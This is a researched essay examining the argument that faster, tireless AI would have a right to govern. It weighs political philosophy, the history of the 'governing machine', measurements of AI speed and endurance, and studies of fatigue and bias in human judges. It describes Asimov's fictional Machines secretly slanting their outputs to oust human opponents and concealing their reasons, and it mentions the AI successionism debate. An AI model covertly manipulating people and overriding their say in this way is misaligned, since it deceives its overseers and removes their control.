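# Would faster, tireless and unemotional AI have a right to rule?

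## The argument and what a right to rule would be

Some people hold that artificial intelligence (AI) ought to govern human beings. They often argue that machines think faster than people, do not tire and are not biased by emotion. The idea is about as old as the electronic computer. The argument rests partly on factual claims about what machines and human officials can do, and partly on political philosophy about who may tell others what to do, and why. Its conclusion is that AI has a right to rule, which is a moral entitlement to make binding decisions for others, as distinct from the power to do so or the skill to do it well.

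In steps, it runs like this:

1. AI systems think faster than human beings.
2. AI systems do not tire.
3. AI systems are free of emotional bias.
4. So AI systems would govern better than human beings do.
5. Whoever would govern better has the right to govern.
6. So AI systems have the right to govern.

Steps 1 to 3 are factual claims that measurements, official records and experiments can support or undermine. Step 4 is mostly factual too, but it does not follow from the first three unless governing well mostly takes speed, stamina and calm. A fast, tireless official with bad aims does more damage than a slow one with the same aims. Step 4 also needs a standard for "better", and people who disagree about whether growth, justice or peace matters most could accept every measurement and still disagree about this step.

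Step 5 is a moral claim, and no measurement of a machine could establish it. Because it doesn't mention machines, it would justify rule by a committee of gifted economists as readily as rule by a computer, and Plato's case for philosopher-kings relies on a similar premise. Step 6 follows logically from steps 4 and 5, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject step 4 or step 5.

### A bus and a better driver

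Suppose a city bus has a driver who is only competent, and a passer-by who taught advanced driving for twenty years would get everyone home sooner and more safely. She is more skilled, but the driver has several things she lacks.

The driver has power, the ability to make things go his way, because he sits at the wheel and works the doors. A hijacker would have that too. The driver also has legitimacy, which means it is morally permissible for him to make and enforce rules, such as forbidding smoking and putting a smoker off at the next stop. He has authority, the moral power to place others under a duty to obey. When he tells passengers to leave by the rear door, they ought to do so because he said so, even if the front door would have served as well. Philosophers call such a reason content-independent. Finally, he has a right to rule the bus, which includes legitimacy and authority and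 adds a claim on other people. They owe him cooperation and must not push him out of his seat, and this applies even to the passer-by who drives better.

Suppose she is on the bus when the driver faints at forty miles an hour. She may grab the wheel, and hardly anyone would blame her. But she has permission only to steer until the bus stops, and no right to change the route or timetable or take over the driver's job.

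Philosophers use "legitimacy" and "authority" in different ways. Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2014), a philosophy blog, makes the same distinction as the bus example. It counts a government as legitimate if it may exist and use coercion, and as having authority if people have a moral duty to obey it. The philosopher David Estlund's definitions, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), are close to these, though other philosophers reserve "legitimate" for a state that holds the full right to rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes a liberty to issue and enforce directives, a power to impose duties by issuing directives, and a right to rule, which combines both with a claim on the subjects.

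Being accepted as a ruler is also different from having a right to rule. The sociologist Max Weber called a regime legitimate when people believe in it because it is old, because its leader impresses them or because they trust its legality. A survey that finds people content to have a machine judge them measures this belief, which is better called perceived legitimacy, but doesn't settle whether the machine has a right to judge them.

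*Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel, 2026) borrows a distinction from political science between input legitimacy, which comes from people's say over who governs, and output legitimacy, which comes from solving their problems. In an experiment by Engel and colleagues, participants earned money at a tedious task and owed 30% of it in tax, which went to one of ten organisations. They could pay to have the recipient chosen by vote instead of at random. The more weight their own vote carried, the more they would pay for it and the more faithfully they paid the tax. Most of them expected, correctly, that other people would also choose recipients they found acceptable, and Engel concludes that they wanted the vote as a means to the result rather than for the sake of having a say. If this holds outside the laboratory, where government involves much more than choosing who receives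 a donation, a machine that delivered good results might win acceptance fairly easily, but its right to rule would still depend on an argument for step 5.

### Three conclusions and a prediction

People who argue for rule by AI may have any of three conclusions in mind, and they often slide from one to another:

- AI may rule if people authorise it.
- People ought to authorise it.
- AI is entitled to rule whether or not people authorise it.

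In the bus example, the matching claims are that the company may hire the passer-by, that it ought to hire her, and that she may take the wheel whatever the company decides. Evidence of her skill is a good reason to hire her, but it doesn't show that she may drive without the company's permission, and step 6 is a claim of this third kind.

Even the modest claim about authorisation needs an account of what counts as authorising, since silence is often not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an example from Lea Brilmayer. If a chairman proposes a meeting, asks for objections and hears none, he may fairly assume that the board agrees. If a window washer makes the same proposal to the board, silence does not mean agreement, because he had no standing to put the question. The entry adds that where no authority exists yet, anyone may propose one. Modern states already have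 authorities, so if officials drifted into relying on a piece of software, the lack of protest would be poor evidence that anyone had given it a mandate.

The claim that people ought to authorise AI to rule is about what would be wise or good, which the philosopher John Simmons gives a reason to separate from whether AI is entitled to rule. He argues that a state is justified if having it is morally better than having no state, but that a particular state is legitimate, able to create and enforce a duty to obey, only if its citizens have actually consented. By that reasoning, even if AI government were the best available and people were foolish to refuse it, it would have no right to rule those who refused.

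Simmons also argues directly against entitlement with a case in which one state annexes another's territory against the inhabitants' will and then governs it well. He expects readers to judge that the annexing state has no right to rule there, however good the results. Philosophers who justify states by what they achieve reply that real annexations bring injustice and violence, and that readers may be reacting to those rather than to the case as described. That suspicion is fair, and the case alone does not refute their view. But it does mean that anyone who infers a right to govern directly from good government must defend that step, which is the kind of inference Estlund named the expert/boss fallacy.

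None of the three conclusions is a forecast. AI might end up in charge by persuasion, habit or force. It might even become what philosophers call a de facto authority, a body that keeps order and that people generally obey because many of them believe it has the right to command. Someone could predict all of this and still think it would be a disaster.

A 2026 dispute over "AI successionism" centred on a related confusion. Writing on his blog Astral Codex Ten in October, Scott Alexander complained that critics were treating two positions as one. He rejects true successionism, which he defines as the view that AIs should take over even if they kill people or override their interests. Handoverism is the view that people should put their own interests first, but that aligned AIs (systems that reliably pursue the aims people meant them to have) might serve those interests well from positions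 of control. He finds this plausible because he considers a state a kind of service provider. In one of his illustrations, an AI runs for president after a constitutional amendment, and he asks whether the reader would vote for it. This is a case for authorising AI to rule, whereas an AI with a right to rule would not need to stand for election.

The argument from speed, stamina and calm can lead to a position between Alexander's two, in which a machine might rule for people's own good without anyone having put it in office. This differs from a handover because nobody would have given the machine power, and from successionism because human interests still come first. Isaac Asimov (1950) described roughly this kind of government in *I, Robot*, two years after a French friar discussed the governing machine in a newspaper.

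### The governing machine since 1948

The friar was Dominique Dubarle (1907–1987), a Dominican and philosopher. He had trained in mathematical logic, according to Futuribles' *DUBARLE Dominique*. On 28 December 1948, *Le Monde* published his article on *Cybernetics*, a new book by the American mathematician Norbert Wiener, under a headline about a *machine à gouverner*, a machine for governing. In *La machine à gouverner*, Triclot (2010) counts the article among the first in the general press on the new calculating machines. He points out that hardly any computers worthy of the name existed at the time, and none in France.

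Dubarle's article, reprinted in Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021), begins with the speed of calculating machines. A machine could work out the path of a shell in thirty seconds, less time than the shell spent in the air, while a skilled human calculator needed at least two days. Dubarle went on to machines that would sort documents, predict the course of an aircraft under fire, run a postal cheque office or play chess. He then asked why a machine could not gather information on production and markets and work out how the situation would probably develop, given average human psychology and the measures open to the government. He also asked why there could not be an apparatus for the whole system of political decisions, which might make up, for good or ill, for the obvious shortcomings of politicians and the usual political machinery.

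Dubarle doubted that politics could be predicted reliably, because he thought it resembled a game whose rules are incomplete and change as the players react. He cited the Gallup poll's recent failure to predict President Truman's election. It seemed to him that such a game could stay stable only if most players failed to understand it and the informed exploited them, or if people willingly deferred to one or a few leaders with arbitrary privileges. He feared a world state in which the "statistical happiness" of the masses depended on deliberate injustice. The state in his article prevails because it is the best-informed player and can leave everyone else a choice between ruin and cooperation, but he does not derive a right to rule from this power.

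Wiener quoted the article at length in a book for general readers, and replied that the danger lay in people rather than in the machine, which was much too crude to control humanity on its own. One person or a small group could use such machines to tighten their hold on everyone else, or leaders could govern by techniques as indifferent to human possibilities as if a machine had devised them. His remark about crudeness described the equipment of the day and is now dated, but his worry about who controls the machine still applies. Wiener also gave a warning that bears on step 4. A machine that can learn will not necessarily make the decisions people would have made, or ones they could accept, and people who leave their decisions to it remain responsible for them.

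Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict" appeared in the June 1950 issue of *Astounding Science Fiction* (Inventaire, *The Evitable Conflict*). In Deseret News's (2026) summary of the plot, it is 2052 and supercomputers known as the Machines already run the world economy. Famine and unemployment have ended, but small faults have appeared. A steel company produces too much, and a canal is two months behind schedule. Stephen Byerley, the world's Co-ordinator, suspects a society of powerful men who resent the Machines and ignore their instructions.

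The robot expert Susan Calvin tells him that he has it backwards. The Machines treat disobedience as data and slant their answers so that a disobedient executive still does the right thing. The faults are deliberate and remove the Machines' opponents from their positions, because destroying the Machines would harm humanity. The Machines will not explain any of this because the explanation might make people unhappy. Byerley protests that "Mankind has lost its own say in its future." Calvin answers that it never had a say, because it was always at the mercy of economic forces, the climate and war.

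Asimov grants the Machines everything in step 4 and irresistible power as well, but neither Calvin nor Byerley asks what entitles them to that power. Calvin's answer compares a ruler to a drought. The comparison is weak on the most important points, because nobody owes obedience to a drought and a drought has no reasons to withhold.

A column on the Czech news site Lidovky.cz in June 2026 gives a popular version of the case. The columnist presents it as an intellectual game and argues that AI is more predictable, faster and freer of ego than politicians and judges. The columnist had recently waited nearly half a year for a court to write three sentences, while software can process thousands of pages in seconds. The columnist grants that software may produce wrong outputs, but not out of vanity, and adds that it does not seek re-election, take offence at critical articles or find friends well-paid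 seats on supervisory boards.

The columnist asks who would set the rules that such a predictable machine applied, suggesting perhaps voters, but then rejects the conclusion. The columnist argues that AI could not replace politicians and judges in the next few years, because law requires understanding the particular case and politics is a clash of values as well as a search for the best solution. The columnist therefore accepts something like steps 1 and 3 but not step 4, and does not reach step 5. The columnist advises politicians and judges to adopt some of the machine's habits, such as sticking to facts and deciding consistently, while keeping their jobs.

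## Measurements of machine speed and endurance

Arguments that machines think faster than people usually begin by comparing components. The best-known comparison is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that also appears in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second. Nerve fibres carry signals at up to 120 metres a second, while processors can exchange them optically at 300 million metres a second. Bostrom adds that microprocessors, unlike brains, do not tire after a few hours of work.

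The division is right. Two billion divided by 200 is 10 million, and 300 million divided by 120 is 2.5 million. The inputs are rough, though. Light travels 300 million metres a second in a vacuum but only about 200 million in glass fibre, which lowers the second ratio to about 1.7 million. Many of the chips used for language models run at 1 to 2 billion cycles a second, slightly below Bostrom's figure. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives the fastest neurons 100 firings a second instead of 200. By its arithmetic, the ratio is still at least ten thousand even if it takes a thousand transistor operations to do the work of one neural operation.

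### From clock ticks to words

The blog post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* explains why so little of this advantage reaches a language model's output. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and needs all the earlier tokens to compute the next one. Each token takes a chain of matrix multiplications (operations on large tables of numbers), about 200 for a model with 100 layers, and each multiplication must finish before the next can start.

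The post's example is Nvidia's A100, a chip with a clock tick of a little under a nanosecond. Fetching data from the nearest memory takes about 30 ticks, and a multiplication large enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds. The model needs 200 of these multiplications, or 20 milliseconds, to produce one token (a piece of a word), so it produces 50 tokens a second. The chip ticks more than 20 million times for each token, which offsets Bostrom's factor of 10 million.

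How much faster a machine is than a person depends enormously on the task. According to a reply beneath the post, 50 tokens a second is roughly 20 words a second, while a fast typist writes one. The machine therefore writes about 20 times faster. At multiplying large whole numbers, according to the same reply, it is at least ten billion times faster.

These figures come from older chips and are not upper limits. One commenter calculated that a chip with a dedicated circuit for every connection in the network could run about a million times faster than a brain, but would need about 310,000 times as much silicon. Another replied that light would take too long to cross anything that size. The 50-token figure also understates how much machines gain from working in parallel, because one bank of chips can serve many requests at once.

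Much of the AI output that companies now measure comes from parallel work. OpenAI counts "agent workdays", each equal to eight hours of continuous running by an AI agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks). Its agents now do 5.7 workdays per researcher per day, up from 0.5, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). By mid-October, more than two-thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once. The median researcher's agents cost about $2,400 a day at list prices. The agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight, roughly double the March rates or more. They did well at monitoring training runs (79%) and badly at writing the code that serves models to users (25%). OpenAI cautions that staff may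 have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved.

Producing a lot of work quickly is also different from judging well. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested models on tasks that call for judgement in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026). Some models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, though they presumably finished much sooner.

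The same article suggests a likely reason. Developers can train a model by trial and error on coding and mathematics because software can check the answers, but success at choosing a research direction is hard to define and slow to show. The same is true of success in much of politics. The blogger Zvi makes a similar complaint about OpenAI's newest model in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, though this is one reviewer's impression and not a measurement. He writes that the model has very high intelligence and very low wisdom, and that it solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted.

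### Reading the public's post

Public consultations are a part of government where machine speed ought to help. The UK government runs about 600 a year, and some receive more than 100,000 responses. Officials normally read a sample, list the themes and then go through all the responses, noting which themes each one mentions. A government AI tool called Consult does most of this. According to DSIT's *Consult*, a page from the UK's science and technology department, the software generates themes, merges duplicates, rewords the themes neutrally and matches them to responses. Officials can change the list of themes before the matching starts.

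Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, tested Consult on a live Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. Six reviewers checked the themes the tool had assigned to each response and corrected them where necessary. They took a median of 23 seconds per response and left 60% unchanged. The evaluators scored agreement using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed themes and wrongly added ones. If the tool assigns themes A and B, and the reviewer wants A, B and C, the score is 0.8. Consult averaged 0.76, and the corrections moved most themes by about one place or less in the order of popularity.

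Consult often missed points outside the list of themes. Reviewers marked 793 responses as containing such points, while Consult marked only 47. The reviewers later said that an earlier, longer list from the tool had contained most of the missing themes, so a better procedure might fix much of this. Still, unforeseen objections are among the main things a government can learn by asking the public.

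The best-known use came later in 2025, during a commission's review of the water industry in England and Wales. According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency*, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking. Consult's rate was about seven responses a second. At the Scottish pace of 23 seconds per response, the experts could have checked only a sample of about 3,400.

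The Independent Water Commission's own account (2025) is more modest. The commission counted 50,114 responses, about 96% of them from four organised campaigns. Staff separately analysed the two campaigns that did not follow the questionnaire. Policy experts read the long submissions from regulators, water companies and environmental groups one by one, so people still did the reading that needed the most expertise.

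The government says Consult agreed with one or both of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. This comparison is unfair to the experts, because matching either of two groups is easier than matching one particular group. A third group of people would probably have beaten 55% on that test too. The F1 scores are a better guide, with Consult scoring 0.79 against one group and 0.82 against the other, and the groups scoring 0.74 against each other.

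The largest evaluation, the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), covered 87,738 responses to a consultation on disability benefits, which 125 people reviewed. Consult scored 0.816 against a single reviewer, while two reviewers scored only 0.710 against each other. But all the reviewers started from Consult's answer and edited it, so two reviewers differ by two sets of edits, while Consult and a reviewer differ by only one. Consult would therefore tend to agree with reviewers more than they agree with each other, even if it were no better than they are.

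A second tool's results show how much the test set-up may matter. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports that the software scored 0.75 against people who had coded responses without seeing its work, and 0.93 against people who had edited its work. The two tests used different questions, so the set-up may not explain the whole gap. Where the department could compare human coders with each other, the tool generally agreed with them about as well as they agreed among themselves, or better. On this evidence, AI can sort consultation responses about as consistently as people and hundreds of times faster. The department estimates that the tool saves 50% to 70% of the cost and time of a medium-sized consultation. The whole job is therefore only two to three times faster, because people still have to design the questions, review the themes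 and write the report.

### How much faster a law could be

The same arithmetic applies to making laws. Suppose a law takes 20 months from the first proposal to a verdict on whether it works. Thinking takes four of those months, or 20%, and consultation, voting and waiting for results take the other 16. If a machine does the thinking ten times faster, the whole process takes 16.4 months. Even if it thinks infinitely fast, the process takes 16 months, a speed-up of only 1.25 times. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster, which can never exceed 1 / (1 − *p*).

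The 20% is an assumption, but the water review's dates are known. Its call for evidence opened on 27 February 2025 and closed 55 days later, on 23 April. The commission published its summary of the responses on 21 July, 89 days after that. There was still no new law, and the UK and Welsh governments had yet to respond and consult on proposals, including possible legislation, according to the UK government's *Independent Commission for Water* page. All these dates would have been the same if Consult had taken no time at all instead of two hours.

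Some of the delay in a process like this is waste. Nobody benefits when responses sit unsorted because the department has too few staff, or when a finished draft waits three weeks for a signature. Machines could remove much of this waste, which would benefit citizens.

The 55 days were different because the public needed them. People had to hear about the 73-question questionnaire, work out what the proposals would do to their bills and rivers, and organise the campaigns that produced nearly all the responses. Debates in a legislature similarly give opponents time to find flaws and persuade a few colleagues. AI could help people read a proposal and write an objection, so some of this time could be cut without loss. But a government that cut the 55 days to two because its software didn't need that long would take away time the public still needed. That might be justified in an emergency, when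 delay also does harm.

Trying a new way of teaching children to read takes a school year, however quickly anyone analyses the scores. Waiting for results like these is neither wasted time nor time for people to object.

AI companies have the same problem with their own work. Employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, guessed in casual polls that its latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR examined the company's internal data and estimated that its models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because speeding up one person doesn't speed up a company by the same amount. METR's own estimate is also uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3, and Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the published version. Still, a near-doubling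 of the pace of AI research is large and suggests that thinking and coding take up far more of that research than the 20% in the law-making example.

### How long a job a machine can finish

The most widely used measure of endurance is METR's time horizon. METR gives people and models the same tasks, mostly in software, and records how long people take when they succeed. It then fits a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as the human time rises. The horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%, so a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model itself may need only minutes, and the horizon is not a limit on how long it can run.

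A 50% success rate is a low standard for an official. METR also gives the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which is much shorter. OpenAI's GPT-5, a 2025 model, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% but only 25 minutes at 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). In February 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an even chance of finishing a task that takes a person 14 hours 30 minutes, nearly two working days, but would fail one time in five at a task that takes 1 hour 3 minutes.

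The horizons have grown since 2025, so a sceptical argument based on that year's figures would be badly out of date. METR added much longer tasks for its November 2026 report, and recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites the news site The Information for this and gives a doubling time of 3.6 months.

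METR acknowledges that its individual estimates are uncertain. When it enlarged its set of tasks in January, METR (2026) raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and cut those for two versions of the older GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. In March, METR (2026) warned that the results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis because models were becoming too capable for the tasks. It had just corrected a modelling mistake, lowering its estimates of recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR also says on its tracking page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it may skip some models because its capacity is limited. The full title of the November report describes the capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

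Outside checks support the trend more than the exact values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts lengthened the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the statistician William Fithian (2026), studied 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

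A more serious objection is that performance on tidy tasks may not predict performance in an office. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that it doesn't. He points out that tests which software can mark automatically leave out the mess of ordinary work, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons. OpenAI's 35% success rate on jobs of four to eight hours fits his view, since a model with a true horizon of a week should do much better. But employees may give their agents unusually awkward jobs, so the office figures may also suffer from selection bias. They are still probably the better guide to how AI would perform in government, because a ministry is more like an office than a test suite.

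### Small errors in long jobs

Long jobs are hard partly because each step is another chance to make a mistake. Suppose a job has 100 steps, an agent gets each one right 99% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the result. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing correctly is 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 37%. To finish 99% of such jobs, the agent would have to get each step right about 99.99% of the time, making a hundredth as many mistakes.

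If models made errors at a constant rate, the 50% horizon would be about three times the 80% horizon. The measured ratio is more than five for GPT-5 and nearly fourteen for Opus 4.6. So length can't be the only thing that makes a task hard, and models must be failing at some short tasks while succeeding at some long ones. Someone who gave such a system a ministry's workload could not assume that it would do the short tasks reliably.

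Under the constant-rate model, the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time would be roughly one sixty-ninth of its 50% horizon. For a model with a 50% horizon of a 40-hour week, that is about 35 minutes, and the wider measured gaps suggest that the real figure is probably shorter. Real steps are also not independent. An agent that checks its work can repair a mistake, which improves its odds, but an early misunderstanding can spoil everything that follows.

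*Vending-Bench* (2025), by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, tests how well models keep working over long periods by having them run a simulated vending machine business. The tasks are simple, such as ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee, but a single run can exceed 20 million tokens. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that failed. In some, the model misread delivery schedules or forgot its orders. In others, it fell into a loop about something irrelevant and rarely recovered. The failures were not clearly linked to when the model's working memory filled up.

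Newer models have long since replaced the ones in that test, so its results are weak evidence of how often such breakdowns happen now. But the test does show that being tireless is different from performing steadily. An AI that forgets its orders while managing a vending machine isn't tired, and rest would not help it, yet its work can still get worse as the job goes on.

### Power, chips and upkeep

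Machines need power, cooling and maintenance to keep running. The blog post on clock speeds estimates, with some uncertainty, that the human brain has about as much computing power as one Nvidia H100 chip. The brain uses 20 watts and the chip uses 700, not counting cooling. The chips are expensive and they fail, so a government that depended on them would need spare parts, technicians and a reliable power station. It would also have to ration computing time, because time spent on tax appeals is not available for hospital planning. Running machines around the clock also costs money, $2,400 a day in the case of one researcher's agents.

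The software also needs maintenance. At the Department for Transport, staff had to rewrite the tool's instructions and retest it whenever they updated the underlying models, and small changes in wording could alter the results.

AI is faster than people in the sense that it reads and writes more per hour and can work on thousands of cases at once. It is not yet faster at making sound judgements on questions where nobody can quickly check the answer, and its speed does little to shorten a process that consists mostly of waiting for people. AI is tireless in the sense that long hours alone don't make its work worse, as long as somebody supplies the power and replaces the chips. An official can give the 400th file of the day to a fresh copy of the software that has processed none of the other 399. The size of this advantage depends on how much worse human officials' work becomes as the day goes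 on.

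## Records of fatigue, mood and inconsistency in human officials

The most famous evidence that officials' decisions change as the day goes on comes from Israeli parole hearings. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) covers 1,112 rulings by eight judges over 50 days. The judges spent about six minutes on each request and stopped twice a day to eat, which split the day into three sessions. They granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session. The share fell almost to zero by the end of the session, then returned to about 65% after the meal.

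The authors suggest that repeated decisions tire judges until they fall back on the easier answer, leaving the prisoner where he is. Refusals did take less work, averaging 5.2 minutes and 47 written words, against 7.4 minutes and 90 words for approvals. But the authors had no direct measure of mental fatigue, and they could not tell whether food or rest made the difference. The parole boards seem not to have noticed any pattern. Of the 16 board members the authors asked, 15 said the order of cases had no bearing on the decisions.

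The fall "to zero" is somewhat misleading. It comes from a graph covering 95% of the cases in each session, and its last points are based on few cases. If the graph covers only 80% of the cases in each session, the drop is about 45 percentage points. Also, nearly half of the "rejections" were postponements, with a new review about a month later on average.

### Lawyers, lunch and the clock

Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, objected that the finding depends on the order of cases being random, or at least unrelated to the timing of meals. They examined 227 further decisions and interviewed people involved in the hearings, including lawyers and a judge. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, summarises their argument that prisoners without a lawyer usually came last in a session and are less likely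 to win parole. Approvals would then fall during a session even if the judge did not tire. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained when they took lawyers into account, but Glöckner notes that they did not report whether it was still as large.

Glöckner's own objection rests on a simulated judge who never makes a mistake or gets tired, but who avoids starting a long case just before lunch. The simulated judge works in one-hour sessions and approves 36% of requests, as the real judges did. Approvals take longer, so with five minutes left, 46% of the cases that deserve refusal would still fit, but only 12% of those that deserve approval. Out of 100 possible next cases, about 29 refusals and 4 approvals would fit, giving an approval rate of about 13%. The longer cases move to the start of the next session and raise the approval rate there.

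This requires the judge to guess how long the next case will take, and Danziger and colleagues say that judges knew nothing about that case in advance. When Glöckner removed the foresight, the decline disappeared. A decline of roughly 15 points returned when he excluded the last 5% of cases in each session, as the original graph had, and let each ruling depend slightly on the one before. He concludes that planning could explain a drop of 15 to 45 points but can't easily explain why approvals were so high first thing in the morning.

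In Nautilus' *Impossibly Hungry Judges*, the psychologist Daniel Lakens argues that the effect is too big to have a psychological cause and that people should stop citing it. According to Glöckner, the reported drop is about two standard deviations, while a joint experiment by 23 laboratories put the effect of mental depletion at 0.04 standard deviations. This is a good reason to doubt that fatigue caused the whole drop, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect.

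Newer data point to a smaller effect. Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, gathered 804 rulings from the same parole system and found that approvals fell from about 60% to around 30% within a session. Elsewhere they put the advantage of an early slot at up to 20 points. The decline appeared both among prisoners with lawyers and among those without, and there was little sign that judges were aiming for a fixed session length. This isn't an independent replication, because it covers the same courts and two of the four authors worked on the original study. The paper also cites research that found earlier applicants did worse before asylum judges, though those judges heard at most five cases a day.

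So a late slot probably hurt prisoners in this system, but nobody has shown how much of the harm came from tiredness. Late slots may also have hurt the public, because Meier and colleagues estimate that each extra percentage point in a prisoner's chance of parole cut his chance of returning to prison by 0.6 points.

People have often used the story of hungry judges to argue for machines. Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, objects that writers on AI in law cite it to answer worries about biased software, although the effect is doubtful. This objection is fair when applied to the original figures. Anyone arguing from human fatigue should use the smaller, later estimate and admit that its cause is uncertain.

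### Sentences after a football defeat

Courts record the time of a hearing but not the judge's mood, so Eren and Mocan (2018), in *Emotional Judges and Unlucky Juveniles*, used football results as a substitute for mood. Louisiana State University's (LSU) team has an enormous following in the state, and betting odds predict its results well, which let Eren and Mocan identify the weeks after an unexpected defeat. They studied 9,234 young first offenders whom 209 Louisiana judges sentenced during football seasons between 1996 and 2012.

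Louisiana judges set sentences about 32 days longer after LSU's football team lost a game that bookmakers expected it to win. That was an increase of about 6% on the average sentence of 514 days, including probation. Unexpected wins had no clear effect, nor did losses in games that were expected to be close. Other teams' surprise results made no difference, which makes it less likely that the finding reflects a seasonal pattern in Louisiana. The effect was stronger among judges with a bachelor's degree from LSU, and it fell mostly on Black defendants.

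There were only 14 such defeats, though, and the estimate of 32 days is imprecise, with a 95% range of roughly 6 to 58 days. The defeats also did not change how often judges chose custody over probation. The effect is small compared with the standard deviation of sentences, which was 339 days. Only 781 of the 9,234 sentences followed an unexpected defeat, so the average effect across all sentences was less than three days. An extra month matters a lot to the child who gets it, but most of the variation in sentences would remain even if judges had no feelings about football.

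### Asylum, noise and bias

Officials can differ from each other far more than one official differs between a good week and a bad one. Schoenholtz, Ramji-Nogales and Schrag (2007), in *Refugee Roulette*, studied American asylum decisions, where a clerk often assigns cases at random. This should give judges in the same court a similar mix of cases, so differences between applicants are unlikely to explain large gaps in the judges' decisions. In Miami, Colombian applicants had a 5% chance of asylum with one judge and an 88% chance with another in the same building.

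Some of the variation was associated with the judges' gender and previous work. *Asylum grant rates by judge's gender and previous work experience* (Pickens, 2019) charts the study's figures. Female judges granted asylum in 54% of cases and male judges in 37%. Among judges who had worked for a non-governmental organisation, the rates were 64% for women and 43% for men. Men who had come from government or immigration enforcement jobs granted asylum in about 35% of cases.

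These gaps are mainly noise, which is unwanted variation between judgements of the same case. Bias is error in one direction. The asylum figures don't show whether women grant too often or men refuse too often, because there is no list of correct answers to compare them with. But two judges who would decide the same case differently can't both be right, so their disagreement reveals noise even without such a list. The football effect involves both noise and bias. Whether a hearing follows a bad Saturday is chance, which adds noise, but longer sentences that fall mainly on Black defendants are a bias against them.

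When a correct answer does exist, the two kinds of error combine in a simple way:

average squared error = bias² + noise²

Here bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the judgements. Suppose the right sentence for an offence is 12 months and three judges would give 8, 12 and 16. Their average is right, so their bias is zero, but their average squared error is (16 + 0 + 16) / 3, or about 10.7. A program that gives everyone 14 months has no noise and a bias of 2, so its average squared error is 4, which is lower than the judges'. A program that gives everyone 16 months also has no noise, but its average squared error is 16, which is higher than the judges'.

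If every court used the same program, the outcome of a case would therefore no longer depend on which judge heard it, which is an advantage for machines. The program would also apply the same bias to everybody, and a defendant could no longer hope for a different judge. It would also have to be consistent in practice, which is not guaranteed. Britain's transport department found that small changes in wording can alter a tool's results.

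Consistency can even be a bad sign. A judge who refuses every applicant is consistent but is no longer weighing each case. *Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law*, which draws on half a million asylum decisions by 441 judges, proposes testing for a similar problem by checking whether an outsider can predict a judge's decision before the hearing. If so, the facts that come out at the hearing may have had little influence on the decision.

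### A bail algorithm on paper

Bail decisions allow a better comparison of human and machine accuracy, because it later becomes known whether the defendants who were released came back to court. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial in jail or at home. New York law at the time required judges to consider only whether the defendant would return to court. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained an algorithm to predict this using New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. The algorithm was not a chatbot but a combination of many small decision trees.

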